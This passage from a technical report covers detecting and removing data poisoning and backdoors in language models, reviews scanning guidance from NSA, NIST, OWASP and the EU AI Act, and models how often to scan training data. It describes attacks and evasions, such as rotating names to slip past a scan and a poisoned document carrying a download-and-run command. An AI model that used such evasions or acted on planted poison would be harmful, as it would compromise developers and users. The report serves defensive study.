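The scan first looks for the tasks on which fine-tuning has changed the model most. It gives the base and fine-tuned models up to 30 prompts for each of 141 tasks, compares the probabilities they assign to each next word, and keeps the three tasks with the largest average difference. Training on unpoisoned data changes these probabilities too, so the scan also collects 90 responses from each model on each of the three tasks. It flags the fine-tuned model if a word or phrase appears in at least 60 per cent of its responses to a task and in none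 of the base model's. One poisoned model used "Guatemala" in 87 per cent of the verses it wrote, while the base model never used it.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned each poisoned model on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The scan identified the right task in 56 of 108 Llama-3.1-8B models and 61 of 108 Qwen2.5-7B models. In many of the others, the attack had failed and the model rarely produced the planted content. Among the 53 Llama models that produced it in at least 60 per cent of responses, the scan identified the right task in 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, which had learned the phrase "make sure" from its training data.

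The first stage is important for avoiding false alarms. When the researchers skipped it and examined the responses on all 141 tasks, the scan flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because benign fine-tuning had given them new behavior on at least one task.

But the scan depends on the developer listing the right tasks. When Sun and colleagues took the poisoned task off the list, the scan passed 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. The scan also missed two of the three successful attacks that made the model mention "birds" in verses, because the base model sometimes did so anyway. An attacker can evade the scan by varying the wording. In one test, an attack that rotated between five names for the same target succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, but no single name appeared often enough to be flagged.

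Sun and colleagues also ran Microsoft's scanner on some of their models. It flagged two of four models with ordinary triggers, a lower rate than in Microsoft's own tests, though four models are too few to establish a rate. It flagged none of the 18 models with task-level poison. Fragments of the planted content appeared in text from all 18, but the scanner searches for a trigger, and these models had none.

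### Ranking training examples by influence

Once a developer has seen a model misbehave, training data attribution can help find the examples responsible. It ranks the training data by each example's estimated influence on the bad output. The most direct measurement would be to retrain the model without each example in turn, but this would take as many training runs as there are examples. Influence functions estimate the result from gradients instead:

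influence(z) = g_bad · H⁻¹ · g_z.

g_z is the gradient of training example z, and g_bad is the gradient that the bad output would have if it were a training example. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z pushed the model towards the bad output. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss (a measure of the model's errors) curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less importance to directions in which the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the data keeps the weights from moving far in those directions.

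Suppose that a model has two weights and the bad output has the gradient (2, 1). The loss curves four times as sharply for the first weight as for the second, so agreement on the first weight counts a quarter as much. Three invented training examples would get these scores:

| Training example | Gradient | Influence without H | Influence with H |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | (3, 1) | 7 | 2.5 |
| B | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
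| C | (1, −2) | 0 | −1.5 |

With the correction, B replaces A as the most likely cause, and C turns out to have pushed the model away from the bad output. H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents representation gradient tracing, a method that does not use gradients of the weights. It describes each example by two lists of numbers from one layer of the model. The first is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The second is the gradient of that state at the start of the response, which describes how the state would have to change to make the response more likely. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the combined lists for the training example and those for the bad output.

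The researchers tested this on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 of which (5 per cent) had a two-letter trigger and a response with altered sentiment. The table gives the precision among the top-ranked examples.

| Model | Representation tracing, top 10 | Representation tracing, top 250 | Influence functions, top 250 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99.8% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99.7% | 4.8% |
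| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 99.9% | 4.2% |

Since there were 250 poisoned examples, precision in the top 250 equals recall. Influence functions did about as well as picking at random. Li and colleagues say that gradient-based methods performed poorly here because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. In tests with false facts instead of a backdoor, 88 to 98 per cent of the top 100 examples contained the planted error.

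The backdoor test was favourable because the researchers started from bad outputs whose prompts contained the trigger, which all the poisoned examples shared. The tests measured only whether the planted examples ranked highest, so they don't show that a model retrained without them would behave well.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to trace harmful behaviour to training data that looks unrelated to it. They used models that had learned to write insecure code and then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They ranked 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar secure ones by their influence on the harmful answers, which they estimated by comparing gradients from the model's last four blocks of layers, leaving out the Hessian (H).

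The reported AUC in this test was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. AUC is the chance that a random insecure program ranks above a random secure one, so guessing would give 0.5. Even at 0.865, most flagged examples could be clean if bad examples were rare. If 100 of 10,000 examples were bad and both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of the clean examples would catch about 22 bad examples and 99 clean ones.

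In a separate experiment, Reddy and colleagues retrained models on filtered data from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They removed the 20 per cent whose gradients best matched those of a collection of unsafe answers. The success rate of one jailbreak method against a Qwen model fell from 47.7 to 37 per cent. Removing the 20 per cent that a language-model judge rated least safe left the rate at 47.3 per cent. So attribution found influences that the judge missed, but the filtering removed about 188,000 examples and the jailbreak still often worked. Nobody had deliberately poisoned Tulu 3, so the experiment does not show how well the method would remove a backdoor.

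### Why attribution needs a bad output to start from

Attribution needs a bad output to start from, because the formula includes g_bad. If a developer tests a backdoored model without the trigger, its answers are normal, and attribution traces them to normal training data. GradSentry looks for poisoned examples before training and needs no bad output, but it assumes that their gradients differ from those of clean examples.

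A user's complaint, a test or a model scan can reveal the bad output. If Microsoft's scanner recovers a working trigger, the developer can use it to produce bad outputs and then use attribution to rank the training data. Attribution is most useful when the poisoned examples share a meaning but no words, since a text search is enough to find a known trigger string or a word like "Guatemala".

Knowing a model's bad behaviour is not always enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the behaviour and tried to identify triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

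The developer must also have kept the training data, or there will be nothing to rank. With a five-hour update cycle like Cursor's, this means saving the interactions used in each update. Computing the gradients is feasible for fine-tuning data. Using a small model, Reddy and colleagues processed all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, a billion examples would take about 8,700 GPU-hours, and longer documents would take more.

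### Retraining or repair

A developer can run these checks after every pretraining or fine-tuning run, or earlier on a saved checkpoint. Some are quick. In Localize-and-Detect, generating the fine-tuned model's responses on three tasks takes about seven minutes on one H100 GPU, and the developer can reuse the base model's responses for later versions. With frequent updates, it would be sensible to compare each version with a much earlier one as well as its immediate predecessor, since a behavior that develops slowly might never change much between consecutive versions.

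If a check finds poison, the safest remedy is to remove the responsible examples and retrain from a model that was never trained on them. This may take only hours if the poison was in the fine-tuning data, but if it was in the pretraining data, the most expensive stage and all later training must be repeated. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the first poisoned example helps little if the poison is spread throughout the corpus. With 250 poisoned documents in random positions, the first appears on average after 0.4 per cent of the run.

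Repairing the existing model needs less compute but is less reliable. Microsoft cites earlier Anthropic experiments in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on only a few of them. Removing half of the attention heads cut the average success rate of attacks on refusals from about 21 to 10 per cent, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Pruning did even worse against the planted negative tone, which became more common when the researchers removed 90 per cent of the network.

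Researchers are still proposing new repairs. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), for example, aims to remove unknown backdoors by using internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. But a developer who doesn't know a working trigger can't easily tell whether any repair has succeeded. Neither repair nor retraining will fix copies of the published weights that other people have already downloaded.

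## What official guidance, law and dataset hosts say about when to scan

None of the main American, allied or European official documents specifies how often to scan data for poisoned examples. Several list events that should prompt a check, such as the arrival of new data or the start of a training run. One widely used American standard requires periodic scans, but only for malicious software, and each organisation chooses its own interval.

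### Checks tied to training runs

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the American edition of joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre also published, gives the most specific advice on timing. The agencies recommend checking a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, not storing anything suspicious, and cleaning the data before every training run. They also recommend that developers repeat verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and that publishers of link lists periodically download the linked material again to check for changes.

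The agencies ask developers to look for poisoned data by running anomaly detection before training, and to check data integrity with hashes, signatures and records of where the data came from. The only other timing they give is "on a regular basis" or "periodically". They also say the interval between checks depends on the system and its use, but that passage is about data drift, the gradual change in the inputs a model receives after release.

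NSA and its partners call filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to specify exact methods. They would like developers of large models to describe their filtering and provide evidence, such as test results, that it works. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data to avoid using it until there is some infrastructure for establishing trust. Few small developers could follow that advice and still pretrain a general language model.

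None of this is compulsory. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

Some of the advice also fits poorly with later evidence. The agencies suggest that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attack. A backdoored model that behaves normally without its trigger would show neither. When there are few poisoned examples, the agencies also recommend adding clean data to outnumber them. Results from Souly and colleagues suggest that this would not stop some backdoors, and results from Clarke and colleagues suggest that it could strengthen others. Developers who buy more data therefore still need to scan it.

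NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is a reference work and sets no requirements. Its sections on poisoning suggest cleaning the dataset before training and then protecting the cleaned copy with integrity and provenance measures, but they do not specify how often to scan. NIST also recommends hash checks on web downloads and warns that finding poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

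The taxonomy's real-world cases support frequent scans more strongly than any of its recommendations do. In 2016, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter, and users poisoned it through their conversations in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt the data behind Gmail's spam filter. Someone also caused VirusTotal, a malware classification service, to misclassify one ransomware family by submitting many similar samples of it.

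In all three cases the attackers created the poison after the first version of the model was in use, counting on the developer to keep updating it. Scanning the original training data would not have found the poison, because it did not exist yet. NIST describes a similar weakness in systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings because the plant's normal behaviour changes over time, so an attacker can imitate faulty sensors during retraining and train the detector to ignore a later attack.

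Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft of the taxonomy's next edition, came out on 9 November and focuses on AI agents. NIST (2026) is accepting comments until 18 December.

### Scheduled scans for malware

NIST also maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must apply and many other organisations adopt. Its control on malicious code, SI-3, is the closest thing to an official scanning schedule. The control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SI-3*, requires periodic system scans at an "organization-defined frequency" and real-time scans of external files when someone downloads, opens or runs them.

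The SI-3 control lets organisations set their own scan frequency, and their choices differ widely. TAMU-CC's *SI-3 Malicious Code Protection*, the policy of a Texas university, specifies monthly scans. Tarleton, another Texas university, scans continuously.

A related integrity control, SI-7, calls for tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. Under an optional addition, the organisation runs these checks at startup, after events it considers relevant to security, or at a frequency it sets. Training data is information, so a developer could use SI-7 as the basis for regular hash checks. But neither control covers data that was poisoned before a contractor delivered it and that contains no malicious code.

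A developer could still follow SI-3's pattern of scanning files on arrival and again at intervals, but repeating a poison scan is worthwhile only if the data or the detector may have changed, because the same rules applied to the same data will give the same result. Antivirus companies constantly add new malware to their lists, so a second antivirus scan of an unchanged file may find something that the first one missed.

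NIST is planning overlays, which are sets of instructions for applying SP 800-53 to AI systems, and has renamed them Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. A draft outline from NIST (2026) lists a series of reports, including one on security controls for AI developers. On the project's page, NIST says the overlays may address training and test data, but still describes them as something it "will develop". It also says that matching the controls to AI developers' practices depends on resources. For now, a developer who wants to extend SI-3 to poisoned data has to do so without NIST's help.

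### OWASP and the EU's AI Act

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common security risks. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommends anomaly detection, vetting data vendors, and version control to track changes to datasets. It also recommends that developers verify their data "during all model development stages", but gives no interval. Another suggestion is to monitor the training loss for signs of poisoning. This could reveal a crude attack, but a few hundred poisoned documents in a large corpus would hardly affect the average loss.

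OWASP published a new edition of its top 10 list of security risks for LLM applications on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Data and model poisoning is now fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

OWASP's longer guide, *Development-time threats*, is more useful for planning scans. It recommends checking new examples before training and also covers examples already in the dataset. It suggests two thresholds, one for deleting very abnormal examples and a lower one for investigating moderately abnormal ones. This would reduce human review, but some rare, valid examples would be lost. OWASP also advises testing detectors on datasets that contain known poisoned examples.

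Where a scan runs can matter as much as when. OWASP points out that treating data to weaken any triggers achieves nothing if an attacker can still alter the treated copy. Its solution is to treat the data in a trusted training environment, separate from the systems where engineers collect and prepare it. A scan before training has the same weakness, because anyone who can edit the files between the scan and the training run can get around it.

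Buyers of data should also be careful with quality certificates, because a supplier could follow ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning, without looking for poisoned examples. OWASP notes that the series does not mention methods for detecting malicious changes.

Unlike these voluntary documents, the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies. Article 15(5) applies to high-risk AI systems, which include some systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. It requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data. Because the duty includes detection, hashes alone would probably not be enough where poisoning is a realistic risk. The article sets no interval for scanning and names no event that must trigger a scan. But another paragraph requires an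 appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the system's life, so a provider that keeps retraining a system on new data would struggle to justify scanning only once.

Under the Act's original timetable, this duty would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those that are part of products already subject to EU safety law from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers should check the Act's current text before relying on the original dates.

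The table compares the documents on timing and on the type of check.

| Document | Interval | Event that calls for a check | Type of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | None | Web download; before training | Poison detection and integrity |
| NSA and partners | None, only "regular" | Before intake; new data or feedback; before every training run | Poison detection, integrity and provenance |
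| SP 800-53, SI-3 | Chosen by the organisation | Download, opening or running of an outside file | Malware only |
| SP 800-53, SI-7 | Optional, chosen by the organisation | Startup or other chosen events (optional) | Integrity only |
| OWASP risk list, 2025 | None | Every stage of development | Poison detection, provenance and version control |
| OWASP development guide | None, only "regular" hash checks | Before training | Poison detection, integrity and provenance |
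| AI Act, Article 15(5) | None | None | Poison detection, where appropriate |

### Hugging Face's scans of each upload

Hugging Face, a platform where many developers publish and download models and datasets, scans files for malware as they arrive. According to its documentation, it runs the open-source antivirus program ClamAV on every file in a repository at each commit, meaning each time someone saves a change to the repository. A visit to the repository's page can also start a scan.

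Hugging Face also inspects files in Python's pickle format, which can run code on the computer that loads them. This check lists the functions a pickle file would call, so users can spot suspicious ones. A third tool, TruffleHog, searches new commits for secrets such as passwords and access keys uploaded by mistake. None of these three tools looks for poisoned training examples.

A malware scan checks whether a file could harm the computer that opens it, either by comparing the file with known malicious programs or by looking for instructions the computer might run. Poisoned text does nothing to that computer and has an effect only after a developer trains a model on it and someone uses the model. A text file of PoisonForge's poems, for example, would pass any malware scan because it contains only poems.

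Hu and colleagues' pretraining poison is a less obvious case because it included a command to download and run a program from an attacker's server. The command is only text in a training document, so opening the document does not run it. An antivirus program might recognise the server's address, but only if someone had already reported it. The command becomes dangerous when a model learns it and an agent built on that model runs it.

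A pickle file can contain only clean examples and still install malware when a developer loads it, so a poison scan doesn't replace a malware scan. OWASP treats malware hidden in pickle files as a separate risk from data poisoning. NIST similarly says of trained models that ordinary vulnerability scans of the files can help with some supply-chain risks, but that finding a poisoned model requires new methods.

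Even if Hugging Face added a poison detector, a host's scans could not catch every kind of poisoning. If a dataset consists of links, as LAION's do, the host doesn't have the pictures a developer will later download. The host also doesn't know which datasets a developer will combine, so it could not test for backdoors like Clarke and colleagues', which depend on the mixture. Whether data counts as poison can also depend on its intended use. A collection of insecure programs would be poison for a coding assistant but useful for training a tool that finds security flaws.

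Hugging Face's repositories make it easier for developers to train on the same version of a dataset that they scanned. Each commit has an identifier, which a developer can use to download that exact version. If the training code downloads the latest version instead, the publisher could change the files between the scan and the training run.

### What organisations have to decide

The closest thing to a common rule is to check data when it arrives and again before each training run. The amount of work this involves depends on how often a developer trains. A company that pretrains a model twice a year would need two scans a year before training, while Cursor, with its five-hour cycle, would need almost five a day. That schedule would rule out most detectors that need a training run of their own.

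The documents also don't define what counts as a scan. A search for random strings and a careful review by a language model could both pass as cleaning the data before training, though they find different things. An organisation therefore has to choose its detectors and the recall it expects from them for the kinds of poison it considers most likely. It also has to decide how many false alarms its staff can review and who has the authority to stop a training run.

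Someone also has to define which events trigger a scan. User feedback arrives continuously, so a rule to check all new data could mean scanning each message as it arrives or a batch just before each update. A new detector might justify rescanning everything the organisation has stored, or only the data it plans to use again. A change in the mixture of sources should also count as an event, even without new data.

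If a customer or regulator later asks for evidence, the organisation would need to show more than the date of the last scan. It would need to show which version of the data it scanned, which detector and threshold it used, and how that detector performed on planted poison. It would also need the hash of the training dataset, to show that it had scanned those same files.

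## Setting the scan frequency: a worked example with three corpora

No published study appears to have measured how scan frequency affects the amount of poison that gets into a model. Official documents leave the interval to each organisation, so a developer has to work it out from the cost of scanning and the likely harm. Researchers in other fields have solved similar problems, such as how often to inspect a machine that can fail unnoticed and how often to refresh a copy of a changing web page.

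Suppose a developer trains on three corpora. The first is a fixed set of 100,000 questions and answers, bought in January and used in four fine-tuning runs a year. The second is user feedback, which grows by 40 batches a day, each with 1,000 examples. The third is a web crawl that gains one archive a month. The sizes, costs and attack rates in this example are invented, except where a source is named.

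### How much unscanned data a training run uses

If the developer scans the feedback corpus every T days and starts a training run at an unrelated time, the last scan will have taken place T/2 days earlier on average. The run will therefore use an average of

40 × T/2 = 20T

batches that no scan has examined. If the run happens to start just before a scan is due, the number is twice as high.

| Scan schedule | Unscanned batches, average | Unscanned batches, worst case |
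|---|---:|---:|
| Every 30 days | 600 | 1,200 |
| Weekly | 140 | 280 |
| Daily | 20 | 40 |
| Scan of the frozen dataset | 0 | 0 |

If one poisoned batch arrives every 100 days, one batch in 4,000 is poisoned. With weekly scans, a run has a 3.4 per cent chance of using an unscanned poisoned batch, compared with 0.5 per cent with daily scans. Scanning the frozen dataset removes this risk, though the scan may still miss some poison.

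A separate scanning timetable is almost useless when a model is updated frequently. Cursor can update its Composer model every five hours. At that rate, a new batch would wait an average of 2.5 hours for the next update but 12 hours for the next daily scan, and about 90 per cent of batches would go into an update unscanned. With hourly scans, about 10 per cent still would. The scan has to be a step in the update, so that training can't start until the scan has finished. Cursor reported an even shorter cycle for its Tab model, which suggests code: it needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

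A five-hour update would use about eight of the developer's batches, or 8,300 examples. At the speed that Zhao and colleagues measured for GradSentry, scanning them would take three to seven minutes. Human review is slower. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the scan would flag about 400 clean examples a day. One person reading one a minute would need nearly seven hours to review them. The developer can avoid delaying the update by setting the flagged examples aside and training on the rest.

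### The interval that costs least

Some scans are impractical to run before every update. For example, a scan that compares all the stored batches may find a pattern spread thinly over several days, but it takes more compute and someone has to investigate the results. The developer has to weigh the compute and staff time against the harm from finding poison late.

*Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes how Barlow, Hunter and Proschan approached this problem for a machine that can fail without anyone noticing. Each inspection has a fixed cost, and so does each day between a failure and its discovery. The best schedule minimises the expected total cost.

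For the feedback corpus, let c be the cost of a scan, m the average number of poisoned batches that arrive per day, and h the harm that each one causes per day until the developer removes it. Scanning every T days costs c/T a day. If the scan catches everything, a batch that arrives at a random time stays in the corpus for T/2 days on average, so the expected harm is mhT/2 a day. The total daily cost is

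c/T + mhT/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when they are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(mh)).

Suppose a full scan costs $200, one poisoned batch arrives every 100 days, and each batch causes $10,000 of harm per day. Then the scan interval is T = √(400/100), or two days.

| Interval | Scanning per day | Expected harm per day | Total per day |
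|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 hours | $400 | $25 | $425 |
| 1 day | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| 2 days | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| 4 days | $50 | $200 | $250 |
| 7 days | $29 | $350 | $379 |
| 30 days | $7 | $1,500 | $1,507 |

Intervals of one and four days both cost only 25 per cent more than the best one, so rough estimates are good enough. The rate m is probably the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows how often attackers poison data like this. If the true rate is four times the developer's estimate, the interval will be twice as long as it should be and the total cost 25 per cent higher than necessary. If the true rate is 100 times the estimate, the total cost will be about five times the minimum. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a schedule that limits the worst-case expected cost when the probability of failure is unknown.

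The interval can also change with the risk. Kaio and Osaki use an approximation that sets the number of inspections per day from the current failure rate, which in the notation used here is √(mh/(2c)). In their numerical test, the approximation cost less than half a per cent more than the exact schedule. If a breach at a supplier makes poison four times as likely, the developer should halve the interval until the risk falls again.

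c should include only the costs of each scan that do not depend on the amount of new data. A language-model judge costs the same per example whether the developer sends it one batch or ten, so its cost does not affect the best interval. This favours scanning each batch on arrival when a scan needs no comparison with older data. Scanning the batches in pairs would save 20 scans a day, but the first batch of each pair would wait 36 minutes for the second. That adds an average of 18 minutes of exposure per batch, which costs $1.25 a day at the assumed rates. Pairing is worthwhile only if starting a scan costs more than about 6 cents.

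*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) likewise recommends scanning all new content for trigger strings and rare patterns before it enters an application's database. It also recommends monitoring for mass updates and near-duplicates, which scanning items one at a time would miss.

The formula assumes that poison does harm for as long as it stays in the corpus. That is roughly true of a feedback corpus that feeds several updates a day, but not of the purchased set, which can do no harm between its four training runs.

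### When the scan misses poison

If a scan has recall r and each scan has a fresh, independent chance of catching the poison, it takes an average of 1/r scans to find a poisoned batch. The first comes after T/2 days on average and the others follow at intervals of T, so the mean exposure is

T/2 + T(1/r − 1) = T(1/r − 1/2).

The best interval becomes

T = √(c / (mh(1/r − 1/2))).

Kaio and Osaki's formula for imperfect inspections contains the same correction. With the costs used before, it gives these results:

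| Recall | Best interval | Mean exposure | Total cost per day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 2.00 days | 1.00 day | $200 |
| 90% | 1.81 days | 1.11 days | $221 |
| 50% | 1.15 days | 1.73 days | $346 |
| 10% | 0.46 days | 4.36 days | $872 |

Kaio and Osaki also studied a version that allows for false alarms. In that version, the first inspection should come after a longer interval than the later ones, because after an inspection, a failure it missed may already be present. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for inspections that take time and can miss failures.

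For poison scans, however, misses are usually not independent. A rule that looks for rare strings will miss a trigger based on writing style every time it runs. Suppose a corpus contains 100 poisoned batches and the detector catches half of them on the first scan. If misses were independent, about three batches would remain after five scans. If the detector gives the same result for each batch every time, 50 will remain however often the developer scans.

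In that case, low recall is a reason to scan less often. Only the share r that the detector recognises benefits from a shorter interval, so the expected harm that depends on T is rmhT/2, and the best interval is

T = √(2c/(rmh)).

At 50 per cent recall, this is 2.83 days, compared with 1.15 days if misses are independent. A different detector would be a better use of the money.

Different detectors can also miss the same poison. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) tested three filters on disguised malicious programs intended to corrupt the training data of a system that keeps retraining on new software files. The filter based on file structure caught 94.2 per cent, the one based on byte distribution caught 25.0 per cent, and the one based on file content caught 18.4 per cent. Together they caught 95.6 per cent, compared with about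 96.5 per cent if their misses had been independent.

The two weaker filters therefore caught only about a quarter of the files that the strongest one missed, instead of the 39 per cent expected if the filters' detections were independent. The combination also rejected 15.5 per cent of the clean data. Dolejš and colleagues tested a single round of poisoning and left repeated attacks over several intervals to future work, so their results don't show how well the filters would work against an attacker who learned from each rejection.

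### When to scan old data again

A new detector is the clearest reason to scan old data again. At the assumed rate, the feedback corpus would receive between three and four poisoned batches in a year, and a detector with 50 per cent recall would miss about 1.8 of them. Running the same detector again would find none of the missed batches. If a new detector recognised half of them, a full scan with it would find 0.9 on average. Removing those would prevent about $9,000 of harm a day, and the scan would cost $200.

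A new base model is also a reason to rescan if the detector depends on the model's gradients or internal activity, as is a new mixture of sources if the detector compares examples with each other.

The developer can tell which results are out of date by storing a hash of each batch with the name and version of every detector that has scanned it. When a rule changes, the developer needs to rerun only that rule. The developer should also keep rejected batches, because a better detector may show that some were clean.

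The purchased set therefore needs far fewer scans than a weekly timetable would give it. If nobody can alter the files without changing their hashes, no new poison can enter unnoticed after delivery. Fifty-two weekly scans at $200 each would cost $10,400 a year and keep returning the same results. Three scans, one on delivery and one after each of two detector updates, would cost $600. The developer also has to check the hashes before each of the four training runs, and store the hashes where nobody who can edit the data can change them.

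### Dividing scans among web sources

A crawl archive also stays the same once its publisher releases it, so most weekly scans of a monthly archive would examine nothing new. The share of new material varies from month to month. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) lists 783 million new addresses among 2.16 billion pages, or 36 per cent. The share was 31 per cent in *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) and 23 per cent in *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

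Attackers can change old pages as well as add new ones, so scanning only new addresses isn't enough. The developer can compare hashes of the extracted text with those from earlier archives and scan every page that is new or different. If a third of the pages at old addresses had changed, an incremental scan of the June archive would cover about half of it. Scanning after the ordinary cleaning steps would reduce the work much further. However, a later change to the cleaning rules could admit unscanned pages, which the developer should then scan.

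Some developers also collect pages directly from websites and have to decide how often to revisit each one. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, studied this for search engines, which need up-to-date copies of web pages. They proved that visiting all pages equally often keeps more copies up to date than visiting pages in proportion to how often they change. In one example, five pages changed between one and five times a day, and there were five visits a day to divide among them. The best plan never visited the page that changed most, because a new copy would soon have been out of date.

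The same plan would be dangerous for poison scans. Removing poison from a page is useful even if the page changes again an hour later, and a source that changes constantly may give attackers more opportunities. If all scans require the same resources and all poison is equally harmful, the formula for the best interval implies that the number of scans should grow with the square root of the rate at which poison arrives.

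Suppose poison arrives nine times as often from one source as from another, and the developer can run eight scans a week. Giving each source four scans leaves as much undetected poison on average as dividing the scans nine to one. The best division is six scans for the first source and two for the second, which leaves 20 per cent less undetected poison on average than either of those divisions.

Some websites announce when a page has changed, and these announcements could trigger a scan before the next scheduled one. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) extends Cho and Garcia-Molina's approach to signals that are sometimes wrong. A poison scan that relies on such signals still needs a regular schedule, because an attacker who controls a website could change a page without announcing it.

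### Attackers who know the timetable

The calculations so far treat poison as arriving at random. Cho and Garcia-Molina checked a similar assumption for ordinary web pages by crawling about 720,000 of them every day for four months, and found that it described the timing of changes well. But an attacker who knows that the developer scans every T days can plant poison just after a scan, so that it stays in the corpus for T days instead of an average of T/2.

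The developer could scan at unpredictable times instead. If the gaps between scans are random and exponentially distributed, the chance of a scan in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one was. If these scans are T days apart on average, the mean wait for the next one is also T days, whether the attacker acts at a random time or just after a scan. A compromise is to divide time into equal periods and scan at a random moment in each. The table gives the mean exposure for a detector that catches every poisoned example.

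| Timing of scans | Poison arrives at random | Poison arrives just after a scan |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed interval T | T/2 | T |
| Random moment in each period of length T | 7T/12 | T |
| Exponentially spaced, mean interval T | T | T |

Random timing therefore does not reduce the mean exposure to an attacker who acts just after a scan, but it prevents the attacker from counting on a safe period. Suppose an attacker has to plant poison two days before a training run. If the developer scans every two days and the run falls just before a scan, the attacker can plant the poison just after the previous scan and be certain it will escape. With exponentially spaced scans averaging one every two days, it would escape only 37 per cent of the time. Poison planted an hour before the run would still escape 98 per cent of the time, so the developer also needs to scan the frozen dataset.

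*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), a mathematical game about secret takeovers, shows when unpredictability is most useful. An attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a computer or a password. Either can take control at any time at a fixed cost, but neither sees when the other has done so. Each player's score is their share of time in control minus the average cost of their moves.

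Against an attacker who learns nothing about the defender's timing, regular moves with a random starting time work better than moves at random intervals with the same average length. Regular moves work very badly against an attacker who finds out when the defender last moved. That attacker can work out the timetable and take control immediately after each move, leaving the defender almost no time in control, unless the defender moves so often that attacking isn't worthwhile.

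When the defender's moves are separated by exponentially distributed random intervals, the attacker gains nothing from knowing when the last one happened. In simulations, Van Dijk and colleagues improved on this strategy by adding a fixed wait after each move before the random interval began. When both players' moves cost the same, this raised the defender's score from 0.13 to 0.16. Across the costs they tried, the improvement ranged from about 15 to 140 per cent. A developer could copy this by never running two full scans within, say, 12 hours of each other.

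A move in *FlipIt* always restores control, but a scan may miss the poison, so the game overstates what a developer can gain by scanning more often. *FlipThem* mentions an extension by Pham and Cid that lets players test whether they control the resource before they act. This test is closer to a scan, and Pham and Cid used the extension to study periodic security assessments.

Random timing also has a drawback when poison arrives at random. According to Cho and Garcia-Molina's formulas, if changes are rare, purely random visits double the share of time a copy is out of date and increase the average age of all copies sixfold, counting the age of an up-to-date copy as zero. The average age increases that much because a few copies go unvisited for a very long time. This increase is more relevant than the doubling if harm accelerates, for instance because each day of exposure adds another poisoned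 model that people go on using.

For the feedback corpus, scanning at a random moment in each two-day period seems a reasonable compromise. It increases mean exposure to randomly timed poison by only a sixth compared with a fixed timetable. An attacker who learned that a scan ran at the start of a period would have three days on average before the next scan, so the developer should keep the times of completed scans private.

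Hiding the timing of training runs can also help. According to *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), an attacker who doesn't know when operators will retrain an industrial attack detector has to inject poison several times without being detected. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the defender would have a 41 per cent chance of catching at least one of five.

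### Preparing for a late discovery

Even with the best interval, a model may learn from poisoned data before a scan finds it. With full scans every two days and perfect recall, a poisoned batch would go unnoticed for one day on average, long enough for about five updates. The developer can limit the damage by saving the model before each update and recording which batches that update used.

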